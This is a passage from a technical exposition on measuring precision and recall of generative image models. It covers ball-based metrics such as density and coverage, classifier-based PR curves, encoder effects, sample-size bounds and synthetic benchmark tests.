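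A generated sample in a crowded part of the real data lies in many balls, so it adds more to density than a sample that lies only in an outlier's oversized ball, which adds 1/k before averaging. In the toy data, the sample at 0.5 lies in two balls and the samples from 7 to 10 lie in one each, so density is 6/10 = 0.6. This is less inflated than the precision of 1, but it is still three times the density without the outlier.

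Their second change was to replace recall with coverage, which also uses balls around real samples:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[\text{some } y_j \in B_k(x_i)\big] .$$

Coverage is the share of real samples whose ball contains at least one generated sample. Naeem and colleagues prefer balls around real samples because models tend to generate many scattered, unrealistic samples, whose balls are large. In the toy data, the balls around 0, 1 and 14 contain a generated sample and those around 2 and 3 don't, so coverage is 0.6. If the generated sample at 0.5 moves to −5, coverage falls to 0.2, as it should. Using real samples also saves computation, because the evaluator computes the balls once per dataset and reuses them for every model.

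| Score | Balls around | What it counts | Toy data | Toy data without 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved precision | Real samples | Generated samples inside at least one ball | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Improved recall | Generated samples | Real samples inside at least one ball | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Density | Real samples | Balls containing each generated sample, divided by k | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Coverage | Real samples | Balls containing at least one generated sample | 0.6 | 0.5 |

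Another advantage of density and coverage is that we can calculate the expected scores of a perfect model, for which P = Q. A generated sample from such a model is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of distances from a given real sample, so it falls inside that sample's ball with probability k/N. On average it falls inside k of the N balls, and dividing by k gives an expected density of exactly 1. For coverage, a real sample's ball contains no generated sample only if its k nearest neighbours in the two sets combined are all real. With large sets of equal size, each neighbour is real with probability one half, so the expected coverage is 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

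Neither result depends on the shape of the distributions or the number of dimensions. Naeem and colleagues used this to choose a k that gives a perfect model an expected coverage above 0.95. With 10,000 samples per set, k = 5 gives 0.969. Improved precision and recall have no such simple formula, because whether a sample lies in one ball depends on whether it lies in others. A perfect model's score therefore varies with the data, and Naeem and colleagues got clearly different values for Gaussians in 64 dimensions and for VGG16 features of faces.

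Density, however, is no longer a proportion and can exceed 1. A model that returned the value 1.5 every time would place all its samples inside four of the five toy balls and get a density of 2. Coverage can miss underrepresented kinds of image because a single generated sample is enough to cover a ball. If a model produces some kind of image at only a tenth of its proper frequency, the same reasoning about ordered neighbours shows that a ball in that region stays empty with probability (1/1.1)ᵏ. For k = 5 this is 62%, so coverage still reflects most of the shortfall. For k = 100 it is less than 0.01%, so almost every ball in the region is covered despite the shortfall.

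### Later variants

Several later metrics keep the idea of neighbourhoods and change the matching rule.

*Precision Recall Cover* (2023), by Cheema and Urner, addresses the blind spot with a second parameter, k′. A real sample counts as covered only if its ball contains at least k′ generated samples, and a generated sample counts as precise only if its ball contains at least k′ real ones. With k′ = 1, recall equals coverage. With k = 100, a region generated at a tenth of its proper frequency has about ten generated samples in each ball, so setting k′ = 50 would reveal the shortfall. Outliers can still distort the results. On the toy data with k = k′ = 2, recall is 0.2, and the only covered real sample is the outlier.

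Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023) proposed a symmetric variant intended to stay reliable in high dimensions. As Sykes and colleagues describe it, the variant extends coverage to precision by drawing a ball around each generated sample and checking whether it contains a real one. Precision is then the smaller of this value and improved precision, and recall is the smaller of coverage and improved recall. A high score requires most samples to pass the tests with both kinds of ball, so one inflated ball does less damage. On the toy data, the ball around 0.5 is the only generated ball that contains any real samples. The extended coverage is therefore 0.2, which is lower than the improved precision of 1, so the final scores are a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.6.

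Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, blame the nearest-neighbour radius itself and replace it with a fixed radius R and a soft edge. A real sample at distance d from a generated one matches it to the degree τ(d) = max(0, 1 − d/R), which falls from 1 at no distance to 0 at distance R. Precision treats these degrees as independent probabilities and averages the chance of at least one match:

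$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - \tau(\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert)\big)\Big) .$$

Recall swaps the roles of the two sets. With R = 2, the toy data have a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.35. The outlier doesn't affect precision because its ball has a fixed radius. However, someone has to choose a single radius that suits both dense and sparse regions.

Kim and colleagues also proposed topological precision and recall in 2023 to estimate the two supports more robustly, and they proved that the estimate converges. Sykes and colleagues object that the proof assumes distributions without tails, and that the method still estimates only the two ends of the curve.

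More recent proposals move further from the original pair of numbers. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2025) uses three entropy-based scores for fidelity, diversity between classes and diversity within classes. *Topological alternatives for Precision and Recall in generative models* (Dmitriev, Trofimov and colleagues, 2025) computes a topological score on raw pixels or sound spectrograms, without an encoder.

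### One framework for whole curves

The ball-based metrics gave up the curve, and the trained classifier kept it at the price of training. Sykes and colleagues get a curve without training by using very simple classifiers. For any point z in the feature space, they compute one score c(X, z) for how well z matches the real samples and another, c(Y, z), for how well it matches the generated ones. The classifier labels z as real if

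$$\gamma\, c(X, z) \ge c(Y, z) .$$

A large γ makes the classifier quick to say "real", and a small γ makes it quick to say "generated". The estimate at each λ is the smallest weighted error over all values of γ:

$$\hat\alpha_\lambda = \min_{\gamma}\big\{\lambda\,\mathrm{FPR}(f_\gamma) + \mathrm{FNR}(f_\gamma)\big\} .$$

They examine four choices of score. In the table, the score for the generated set follows by exchanging "real" and "generated".

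| Family | Score of z for the real set |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Real samples among the k nearest neighbours of z in the pooled data |
| Kernel | Real samples within a fixed distance σ of z |
| Improved precision and recall | Balls around real samples that contain z |
| Coverage | Real samples inside the ball from z to its k-th nearest generated sample |

In the toy data, the three nearest neighbours of a new point at 0.8 are 1, 0.5 and 0, of which two are real samples and one is generated. With k = 3, the nearest-neighbour classifier labels the point as real whenever 2γ ≥ 1, so the label changes at γ = 0.5. The kernel family uses a distance σ instead of k. A fixed σ limits the influence of outliers because no single sample can cover a huge region.

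The older metrics lie at one extreme of these families. When γ is infinite, the classifier labels a point as real if it has any real match. In the usual setup, where the same samples define the classifier and test it, every real sample matches itself, so the false positive rate is zero. The false negative rate is the share of generated samples with a real match. With scores based on balls around samples, this share equals improved precision. Sykes and colleagues rewrite the coverage-based metrics and probabilistic precision in the same way.

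They also show that coverage can be derived from the nearest-neighbour family. Suppose a ball centred on a generated sample and reaching its k-th nearest generated neighbour contains a real sample. The closest such real sample has fewer than k generated samples and no real samples closer to the centre, so it is also among the centre's k nearest neighbours in the pooled data. The ball test and the pooled-neighbour test therefore agree on whether a generated sample has any real match.

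Using the full family instead of the single score can change the result, because the curve takes the minimum over γ. In the toy data, the generated samples from 7 to 10 each lie in only one real ball, the outlier's, but in two to five generated balls. With γ = 1, the classifier labels these samples and all five real samples correctly, and misclassifies only the generated sample at 0.5. The precision end of the curve is therefore 0.2, whereas improved precision was 1. Recall also drops, from 0.8 to 0.2, which is too low however the data are interpreted. Comparing the two sets of balls removes the outlier's effect on precision, but the estimate is now pushed down for a different reason.

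### Data splitting and the choice of k

The same samples are used both to define the classifiers and to measure their errors. Each real sample in the toy data lies in its own ball, which counts as evidence that it is real, but a new real sample would have no ball of its own. Sykes and colleagues therefore split the data, as Simon and colleagues had done, and use one half of each set to define the classifiers and the other half to measure their errors. Because a classifier may now mislabel some real samples at every γ, the estimate could rise above 1. To prevent this, they add two trivial classifiers, one that labels everything as real and one that labels everything as generated.

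Splitting also changes how to interpret improved precision when P = Q. The generated samples are then just like fresh real samples, and some of them fall outside every ball, so the score stays below 1 even though the model is perfect. Testing held-out real samples would show why, because about the same share of them would also fall outside.

The second change is to let k grow with the number of samples N, as it should according to the theory of nearest-neighbour classifiers. Published metrics fix k at 3 or 5. Suppose that real samples make up 40% of the data around some point. At λ = 1 the right label there is "generated", but a vote among three neighbours is wrong 35% of the time, however large N is. By a standard inequality, the chance of a wrong vote here is at most e^(−0.02k), which is 14% for k = 100 and two in a billion for k = 1,000. But k must stay small compared with N, or the vote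 will include distant neighbours that carry little information about the point.

Sykes and colleagues prove that, with splitting, the average nearest-neighbour estimate converges to the true precision at every λ if k grows without limit while k/N shrinks to zero. Setting k to the square root of the sample size N meets both conditions. With this rule, k is 100 for 10,000 samples (1% of the data) and 1,000 for a million (0.1%). Fixed values such as k = 3 or k = 5 don't meet the first condition because they don't grow with the sample size.

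### Two biases that can cancel

Reusing samples makes the classifier look better than it is, so the error rates and the curve come out too low. An imperfect classifier makes more mistakes than the best possible one, so the curve comes out too high. Splitting removes most of the first bias and leaves the second. (A little of the first remains, because the evaluator still picks the best γ on the test half, and the smallest of several noisy error rates tends to be too small.)

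A calculation with the nearest-neighbour family shows the size of both. Suppose P = Q, so the true precision at λ = 1 is 1, and let k = 3. With reused samples, each sample is its own nearest neighbour, which gives one vote for the correct label. It is mislabelled only if its other two neighbours both come from the other set, which happens a quarter of the time. The two error rates are therefore 0.25 each, and the estimated precision is their sum, 0.5. With splitting, the classifier can only guess, so the error rates add up to 1, which is the true precision.

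The next table repeats this for k = 101 and adds a second case, in which real samples make up 70% of the pooled data in one half of the space and 30% in the other. The true precision in that case is 0.6. The calculation assumes enough data for all the neighbours to lie in the same region.

| | True precision at λ = 1 | k = 3, reused samples | k = 3, split | k = 101, reused samples | k = 101, split |
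|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = Q | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Regions of 70% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For small k, reuse gives values that are too low, and splitting gives values that are correct or too high. For large k, a point's own vote hardly matters and the overall vote is reliable, so the two procedures nearly agree. In simulations with Gaussians, Sykes and colleagues also found that splitting made a large difference at k = 4 but little at k = 100.

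In high dimensions, the assumption about neighbours fails, and the biases can cancel. In the extreme case, a sample's neighbours are so far away that they are equally likely to be real or generated, even if P and Q differ. With k = 3 and reused samples, the estimate at λ = 1 is then 0.5 for any pair of distributions, while the more principled estimate with splitting is 1. Reuse therefore gives the exact answer when the true value is 0.5, but splitting does when P = Q, because the true value is then 1. Sykes and colleagues suspect that this kind of cancellation explains some encouraging results in the literature, and reuse did not consistently help in their own experiments.

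A test whose true curve is low will favour an estimator that tends to come out low, and a test with identical distributions, where the true curve is high, will favour one that tends to come out high. Good agreement in one test is therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work on a new model.

More data would eventually settle the matter, but possibly not at any realistic sample size. For the kernel approach, Sykes and colleagues bound the error of an idealised version that computes the total variation distance between the two estimated densities. If P and Q have smooth densities and light tails in d dimensions, the expected error at a given λ is at most a constant times

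$$\frac{\lambda + 1}{N^{1/(2+d)}} .$$

For the classifier that can be run in practice, they prove a bound of the same order on the bias but not on the random scatter. Halving the bound takes 2^(d+2) times as many samples, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as many in 64. The bound covers the worst case, and features that vary mainly along a few directions may need far fewer samples, but the smallest encoder that Sykes and colleagues use has 384 outputs.

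## What theory says an encoder can do to the curve

An encoder can affect a PR curve in three ways. It can discard information, which changes the true curve. It can change the distances between samples, which shifts nearest-neighbour estimates without changing the true curve. Its number of outputs sets the dimension of the feature space, which affects how many samples a good estimate needs. More images help with the last two effects, but they can't restore information the encoder has discarded.

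### Lost information raises the true curve

The encoder φ maps an image x to a vector φ(x). The true curve in data space compares P with Q, while the true curve in feature space compares the distributions of φ(x) for real and generated images. In either space, precision at λ is the smallest value of λ FPR + FNR that any classifier can reach.

1. Take any classifier g that labels feature vectors. Encoding an image and then applying g is also a way to label images, so g(φ(x)) is a classifier in data space.
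2. This combined classifier makes exactly the same mistakes as g, so it has the same false positive and false negative rates.
3. The minimum in data space therefore covers every classifier available in feature space, plus those that use details the encoder discards. A minimum over more classifiers cannot be higher.

In symbols, with φP and φQ for the two distributions of features,

$$\alpha_\lambda(P,Q) = \min_f \{\lambda\,\mathrm{FPR}(f) + \mathrm{FNR}(f)\} \;\le\; \min_g \{\lambda\,\mathrm{FPR}(g\circ\varphi) + \mathrm{FNR}(g\circ\varphi)\} = \alpha_\lambda(\varphi P, \varphi Q) .$$

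Recall is precision divided by λ, so the same inequality holds for recall, and the true curve in feature space always lies on or above the true curve in data space. Simon and colleagues showed that any suboptimal classifier overestimates the curve. An encoder has the same effect because it limits which classifiers are available.

A constant encoder, which maps every image to the same vector, is the extreme case. A classifier must then give all samples the same label, so precision at λ is the smaller of λ and 1. This is the curve of a perfect model, even if the generator produces only white noise.

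Information theorists call this principle the data processing inequality. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) explains that applying the same map to two distributions can only make them more similar. Pillutla and colleagues use the inequality for text and add that an encoder loses nothing if the data are discrete and every distinct item gets its own vector.

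An encoder can erase the difference between a dropped mode and an invented one. In the earlier example with four outcomes, P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0), Q = (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.5), and precision at λ = 1 is 0.5. If an encoder gives outcome 3 (the dropped mode) and outcome 4 (the invented mode) the same vector, they become a single outcome with probability 0.2 under P and 0.5 under Q. Precision at λ = 1 rises to 0.7, and the highest precision and highest recall both rise to 1, so the curve looks like that of a model that produces the right outcomes in the wrong proportions.

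If the encoder merges cells 1 and 2 instead, the distributions become (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). The wrong proportions disappear, and the curve becomes a rectangle with its corner at precision 0.5 and recall 0.8. At λ = 1, precision is still 0.5, because the best classifier already gave cells 1 and 2 the same label.

Merging outcomes leaves the whole curve unchanged only if they have the same ratio of Q to P. In principle, an encoder that outputs only this ratio would preserve the curve exactly. But the ratio depends on Q, so every new model would need a new encoder. A fixed encoder that gives two different images the same vector will change the curve for any model that gets the relative proportions of those two images wrong.

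The inequality also applies to each further step of processing. In a plain chain of layers such as VGG16, each layer computes its output from the one before, so the true curve cannot fall from one layer to the next. Sorting the features into 20 clusters cannot lower it either, and may raise it. Joining the outputs of two encoders into one longer vector gives a true curve on or below both of the originals.

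Small differences in each feature can add up in a long vector. Suppose the features are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, and the generated mean differs from the real mean by 0.3 in every feature. At λ = 1, precision and recall are both 0.88 with one feature, 0.64 with ten, 0.13 with a hundred and 0.003 with 384. So curves from a short and a long feature vector can differ even for the same model and with unlimited data.

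The encoder with the lowest true curve is not necessarily the best one. The curve in data space is a poor target, since a faint artefact in every generated image reduces it to the point (0, 0). A useful encoder therefore has to discard some information. Siry and colleagues suggest limiting the sets that the definition may use to get more useful results, and an encoder is one way to do this. The inequality gives the direction in which an encoder changes the curve, but it does not show whether the discarded difference was a harmless artefact or a missing breed of dog.

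### How a ranking can reverse

If every encoder raised all models' curves by the same amount, rankings would survive. A small example shows why they may not. Suppose the real images are split equally between cats and dogs, and each species is split equally between indoor and outdoor scenes. Three models each produce half of the combinations:

- Model A makes only cats, half of them indoors and half outdoors.
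- Model B makes only indoor scenes, half with cats and half with dogs.
- Model C makes cats indoors and dogs outdoors, in equal numbers.

With all the information, the three models have the same curve, a rectangle with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The table gives the highest precision, then the highest recall, when an encoder keeps only the species or only the setting. All these curves are rectangles, so "1, 1" means the whole curve is perfect.

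| | Full information | Species only | Setting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (only cats) | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Model B (only indoors) | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Model C (cats indoors, dogs outdoors) | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With the species encoder, B looks perfect and A misses half of the data. With the setting encoder, the order is reversed. A larger sample would not change either result, because neither is an estimation error.

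A and B really are tied here, but an encoder can also rank the worse of two models higher. Suppose A instead made 80% cats and 20% dogs, still split evenly between indoors and outdoors. With full information, precision and recall at λ = 1 would both be 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, and A's curve would be on or above B's everywhere. The species encoder would still give B a perfect curve and leave A at 0.7. The inequality holds for each model separately and doesn't constrain the gap between them.

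Checking one encoder against another can miss a fault, as Model C shows. Both encoders give it a perfect curve, although it never produces an outdoor cat or an indoor dog. Each encoder keeps only one of the two properties, animal or setting, so neither can detect the missing combinations. An encoder that kept both would reveal the fault.

The choice of encoder can affect precision in the same way. If the real images were all cats and a model produced cats and dogs in equal numbers, the highest precision would be 0.5 with the species encoder and 1 with the setting encoder.

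### The same information at different distances

If every image can be recovered from its vector, the inequality applies in both directions. Neither encoding nor decoding can lower the curve, so the true curves for the images and the vectors are identical. Reversibly stretching, bending or twisting the feature space therefore has no effect on the true curve. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* notes the same invariance for every divergence that obeys the data processing inequality.

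Most estimates of precision and recall, however, use distances, so stretching an axis can change them. Suppose there are two real samples at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and one generated sample at (0, 0.9), and we compute improved precision with k = 1. The real samples are 1 apart, so each has a ball of radius 1. The generated sample is 0.9 from (0, 0), so it is inside that sample's ball and precision is 1. Doubling the second axis leaves the real samples and their balls' radii unchanged but moves the generated sample to (0, 1.8), outside both balls. Precision drops to 0, as it would with any stretch of 12% or more.

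Rescaling the feature space affects some estimators but not others. Rotating the space, or multiplying every axis by the same number, changes no nearest neighbours, so it doesn't affect improved precision and recall. Uniform scaling does affect metrics with a fixed radius, such as probabilistic precision and recall, unless the evaluator rescales the radius too. A linear classifier can compensate even for unequal scaling of the axes by adjusting its weights, at least if training doesn't penalise large weights.

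Feature vectors have no natural units, so these changes of scale matter for real encoders. If one output varies a hundred times as much as another, an equally unusual difference in it adds 10,000 times as much to the squared distance. An encoder might keep a butterfly's colour in one output that varies very little, and colour would then hardly affect a nearest-neighbour estimate. Two different photographs rarely get exactly the same vector, so much of the information people describe as lost is probably still there at a small scale. The true curve in feature space may then be as low as the one in data space, even though the estimates are close to what they would be if the information were gone.

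Distances in the feature space matter less to the nearest-neighbour estimate as the sample grows. Sykes and colleagues, in their proof that the estimate converges, derive the limit of the classifier's error rates when k stays fixed and the sample grows. This limit depends on k, on the weights λ and γ, and on the share of real samples among all samples at each location. A smooth, reversible change of the feature space moves the locations without changing those shares, so the limit stays the same. If k also grows, as the proof requires, the estimate converges to the true curve.

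The amount of data needed depends on the dimension. Suppose the encoder separates indoor from outdoor scenes by 0.1 along one axis, while m other features vary freely between 0 and 1. Nearest neighbours will mostly share a setting only if samples are typically less than 0.1 apart in the other features. If 10,000 points form a regular grid in those features, the spacing is 0.01 for m = 2, about 0.40 for m = 10 and about 0.87 for m = 64. With ten features, reducing the spacing to 0.1 takes 10 billion points.

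### The cost of dimension

The error bound that Sykes and colleagues proved for the kernel approach reflects this problem. It is proportional to (λ + 1)/N^(1/(d+2)) for N samples in d dimensions. The bound assumes that the distributions have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with spread K, and that the length of the density's gradient, integrated over the whole space, is at most a constant R. Their estimator replaces each sample with a uniform ball of radius σ and calculates the exact precision for the two smoothed distributions that result.

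The error has two sources:

- **Smoothing.** Each smoothed distribution is a blurred version of the real one. Blurring costs at most Rσ/2 in total variation, so a small radius is better.
- **Chance.** With a small radius, few samples contribute at any one point. The bound on this error grows like σ^(−d/2)/√N, so a large radius is better.

Choosing σ in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)) makes both errors shrink at the rate in the bound. At d = 10, halving the bound takes 4,096 (2^12) times as many samples. Going from 10,000 samples to 50,000 lowers the bound by about 13% in ten dimensions and by 0.4% in the 384 dimensions of the small DINOv2 encoder.

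The bound describes how the error scales but gives little idea of its size. For d = 10, N = 10,000 and a ball radius equal to K, the paper's bound on the chance error alone is more than 9, although a total variation distance never exceeds 1. The factor λ + 1 is also crude, because it makes the bound grow without limit as λ increases, even though a constant estimate of 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5.

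It is also an upper bound for one idealised estimator, and a better method might need far fewer samples. Ruling that out would require a matching lower bound, which applies to every possible method. Sykes and colleagues were still working on one when they wrote the paper, and they expect the rate to be optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

One reason to take that expectation seriously is that estimating a distance between two distributions is often only slightly easier than estimating the distributions themselves. In *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance*, Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) studied discrete distributions with many possible outcomes. When one of the two distributions is known, the best method with n samples is about as accurate as plugging in the observed frequencies from n ln n samples. For n = 10,000, n ln n is about 92,000. If a similar gain carried over to features in ten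 dimensions, it would lower the bound above by only about 17%.

Smoothness could help more. For densities with s orders of smoothness, the best rate for estimating the density itself is N^(−s/(2s+d)), which equals the rate above when s = 1. With s = 10 and d = 10, the rate is N^(−1/3), so halving the error takes only eight times as many samples. However, estimates based on the uniform balls can't benefit from the extra smoothness, and nobody knows how smooth the feature distributions of real images are.

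### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The number of encoder outputs may also overstate the difficulty. Pictures of faces differ in pose, lighting, age and so on, and if a modest number of such factors explains most of the variation, the features lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. On a surface of dimension m, the number of samples in a small ball of radius σ shrinks like σ^m, much more slowly than σ^d. Repeating the trade-off between smoothing and chance with m in place of d suggests a rate of N^(−1/(m+2)). For a ten-dimensional surface among 384 outputs, halving the error would take about 4,096 times as many samples, compared with about 10^116 times as many under the original bound.

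This argument is a heuristic that the theorem does not cover, because a distribution on a surface has no density in the surrounding space. Each smoothed distribution spreads its mass over full-dimensional balls, so its total variation distance from the true distribution is 1 for any radius, and the proof fails. Data that are only close to a surface have a density, but it is very steep, which makes R large. Nearest-neighbour classifiers look more promising here because they only have to label samples correctly where samples occur.

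Results of this kind already exist for other ways of comparing distributions. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Estimating Distributions on Low-Dimensional Spaces* starts from earlier analyses of GANs, in which the exponent in the error rate depends on the dimension of the data's support, not that of the surrounding space. For the simplest kind of smoothness and a ten-dimensional support, halving the error takes roughly a thousand times as many samples. But these analyses measure error as the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any sufficiently smooth function. If the real and generated features lie on two separate surfaces that are very close together, these averages are almost the same, but total variation is at its maximum and the true PR curve is the point (0, 0).

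### What a finite sample can prove

A low dimension is not enough on its own, according to *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (Shi, Wang and Ma, 2026). The paper studies the trade-off function T(t), which is the lowest possible false negative rate when the false positive rate is at most t. Precision at λ is the minimum of λt + T(t) over all t, so results about T carry over to the PR curve.

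A test can try to decide whether T lies above one benchmark curve or dips below a second, lower one. Without assumptions about P and Q, the worst-case probabilities of the two possible mistakes add up to at least 1 for any such test and any sample size, provided the lower benchmark starts above zero. By this measure, no test does better than one that ignores the data, even when P and Q are distributions of a single number.

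No sample size is large enough to estimate the curve accurately for every pair P and Q, because the two can differ in details too fine for the sample to capture. Let P be uniform over a huge number of outcomes, and let Q favour a randomly chosen half of them. If the sample is much smaller than the number of outcomes, almost no outcome appears twice, so we can't tell from the data which half Q favours. This is consistent with the convergence proof for nearest neighbours, which shows only that the estimate eventually converges for any fixed P and Q.

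Testing becomes possible if the best classifiers come from a sufficiently simple family. Shi and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and show that it must be finite. They then construct upper and lower limits for the whole curve. The upper limit holds for any P and Q, because one classifier that makes few mistakes is enough to prove that the curve is low. The lower limit holds only if the family contains the best classifiers, because failing to find a good classifier in the family does not rule out one outside it.

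By the inequality for encoders, the true curve in data space lies on or below the one in feature space, so an upper limit computed from features is also a valid upper limit for the original images. This holds for any encoder, even a bad one. If there is convincing evidence from features that a model's recall at some λ is below 0.6, its recall in data space at that λ is also below 0.6. This does not establish whether people would care about the difference.

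The limit can also be fairly tight without a very large sample. An evaluator can train a classifier on one part of the data and use its score as the only feature for the rest. The simplest test from Shi and colleagues, which uses only cut-offs on a single number, can then be applied to that score. With 5,000 held-out samples of each kind, both measured error rates are within 0.021 of their true values for all cut-offs at once, with 95% confidence. The upper limit on precision at λ = 1 is therefore the measured value plus 0.042, whatever the encoder's dimension.

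Searching through all linear classifiers with the same data used to measure their errors requires a larger margin of error. With 384 features and 50,000 samples of each kind, the general method of Shi and colleagues adds 0.54 to a measured error rate of 0.1, which makes the limit almost useless. With a million samples it adds 0.07. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, not exponentially. This slower growth is possible because the method sets no lower limit on the curve, so a model whose features no linear classifier can tell from the data's may still differ in a way that only a more complicated classifier could detect.

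## Tests where the right answer is known

Theoretical results describe how fast an estimate improves with more data, but rarely give its error on a particular sample. To measure that error, researchers choose P and Q, compute the true curve and compare it with the estimate. The true curve is easy to compute when both densities have a formula, because the best classifier at each λ is known. Sykes and colleagues apply this classifier to 100,000 simulated samples and count the ones it misclassifies.

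To score an estimate, they take the regions under the estimated and true curves and divide the area of overlap by the total area the two regions cover. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions don't overlap. The same error lowers the score much more when the true curve is low. If the true area is 0.06 and the estimated region contains it but has an area of 0.12, the score is 0.5. The same error of 0.06 on a true area of 0.8 gives a score of 0.93.

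### Gaussians in 64 dimensions

The simplest test uses two Gaussians of equal width in 64 dimensions, with centres between one and three standard deviations apart. Sykes and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from each and repeated each setting ten times. They compared the families of classifiers that extend the older metrics to whole curves, with k = 4 or k = 100 and with or without data splitting. The table gives the overlap scores for three of the families. Each cell lists the score for centres one standard deviation apart, then the score for centres three apart.

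| | Improved precision and recall | Nearest neighbours | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4, reused samples | 0.43, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 |
| k = 4, split | 0.69, 0.13 | 0.71, 0.33 | 0.73, 0.48 |
| k = 100, reused samples | 0.91, 0.83 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.96 |
| k = 100, split | 0.81, 0.63 | 0.87, 0.84 | 0.92, 0.93 |

Coverage scored best in 15 of the 16 combinations of distance, k and splitting, and improved precision and recall scored worst in all 16. The choice of k mattered more than the family. With k = 100, even the weakest family scored 0.83 or more on reused samples.

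At k = 100, every family, including the fixed-radius kernel, scored higher with reused samples than with split samples at all four distances. This is consistent with the convergence proof, which concerns what happens as the sample grows without limit. Splitting leaves only 5,000 samples of each kind to define the classifiers, and it removes one of two biases that can cancel each other. Sykes and colleagues still used splitting with k = 100 in their next test because the proof covers that combination.

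In the four-mode mixture test described earlier, the nearest-neighbour and coverage curves coincided and were very close to the true one. The kernel curve was good in the middle but poor near the two ends, where its fixed radius does not separate the thin tails well. Improved precision and recall gave a curve that was too high and missed the bends caused by re-weighting. The same metric was too low in the shifted-Gaussian test with k = 4 and reused samples, so a user can't correct it by always adjusting in one direction.

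The mixture is an easier problem than its 64 dimensions might suggest. The two closest modes are 16 standard deviations apart, so a sample's neighbours nearly always come from its own mode, and the estimator only has to compare how many real and generated samples each mode contains. Features of real and generated faces are unlikely to form such well-separated clusters.

### Gaussians fitted to face features

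Sykes and colleagues built a hybrid test from photographs, a face generator and an encoder, so that the features are closer to real ones but the right answer is still known.

1. They passed 50,000 photographs from FFHQ through the small DINOv2 encoder. They then found the directions along which these features vary most and kept only the first d of them.
2. They did the same with 50,000 faces from StyleGAN at each of 11 truncation settings, from 0 (every face nearly the same) to 1 (no truncation). All the generated features went into the same d directions as the photographs.
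3. They fitted a Gaussian to each projected set. Samples from these Gaussians served as the test data, and the true curve followed from the known densities.
4. They estimated the curve from the samples, computed the overlap score and averaged it over the truncation settings.

The number of directions, d, sets the size of the encoder. Dropping directions discards information, so by the inequality for encoders, the true curve at a small d lies on or above the true curve at a larger d.

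When P was the Gaussian for the photographs and Q the Gaussian for truncated StyleGAN faces, all the methods got worse as d grew. The overlap score of the nearest-neighbour estimator with splitting fell from about 0.9 with two directions to about 0.3 with 50. If the estimated region contains the true one, a score of 0.3 means the estimated region is more than three times as large as the true one. Fifty is a small fraction of the 384 directions this encoder provides.

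Part of the drop from 0.9 to 0.3 comes from how the score is defined. As d grows, small differences between the two Gaussians add up and the true curve sinks towards (0, 0), where the same absolute error lowers the score more. The drop therefore reflects both harder estimation and a lower true curve.

Improved precision and recall clearly scored highest in this comparison, although it had scored lowest throughout the test with shifted Gaussians. Sykes and colleagues attribute this result to its tendency to underestimate. Suppose one estimated region is half the size of another. The smaller one scores twice as high if both contain the true region, but half as high if the true region contains both. The true region here was tiny, so an estimator that tends to underestimate had an advantage whether or not its estimates reflected anything about the faces.

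The advantage reversed when Sykes and colleagues compared the Gaussian for each truncation setting with itself. The true region is then the whole unit square at every d, so the overlap score is the area under the estimated curve. The score of improved precision and recall dropped very quickly as d increased, and Sykes and colleagues later give its value as 0.66. The nearest-neighbour and coverage estimators did much better. The nearest-neighbour estimator without splitting was the best overall, though it used a different k from coverage.

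Sykes and colleagues built two mixtures with one Gaussian in common, a case that favours neither bias. P combined the Gaussians for truncation settings 0.3 and 0.5, and Q combined those for 0.3 and 0.9. In high dimensions, the Gaussians hardly overlap, so the true curve is close to a rectangle with its corner at precision 0.5 and recall 0.5. They report that the scores from improved precision and recall stayed steady and reasonable as the dimension d grew, while those from the nearest-neighbour methods fell very fast towards 0.

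That last result is puzzling because overestimation alone can't push the score below 0.25. The true region has an area of about 0.25, and an estimated region that contains it can't be larger than the unit square. A score near 0 would mean that the estimates were far too low. With splitting, this should hardly ever happen, because an imperfect classifier makes too many mistakes, which raises the estimates. The result is a reason to doubt the nearest-neighbour methods in high dimensions, but the usual explanation of their bias doesn't account for it.

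A more basic limit of the hybrid test is that a fitted Gaussian keeps only the mean and covariance of the features, the same two quantities that FID uses, and loses clusters, curved surfaces and outliers. Sykes and colleagues cite work in which a mixture of Gaussians describes Inception features better than a single Gaussian does. Their true curve is therefore correct for the Gaussians but may be far from the curve for the faces. They also ran the test with only one encoder, so it shows how the number of features matters but not whether DINOv2 is a better choice than VGG16.

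### Two sets from the same distribution

The true curve for real images is known in one case, when both sets come from the same distribution. Their features then also have the same distribution, so the true precision and recall are both 1 in every feature space.

Sykes and colleagues ran this check with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model with about three billion parameters. They generated two sets of 40,000 landscapes with the same prompt and guidance strength but different random seeds. They then compared the sets using DINOv2 features. The improved precision and recall method gave a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74. Coverage gave 0.97 for both, and the nearest-neighbour estimator with splitting gave 1 for both.

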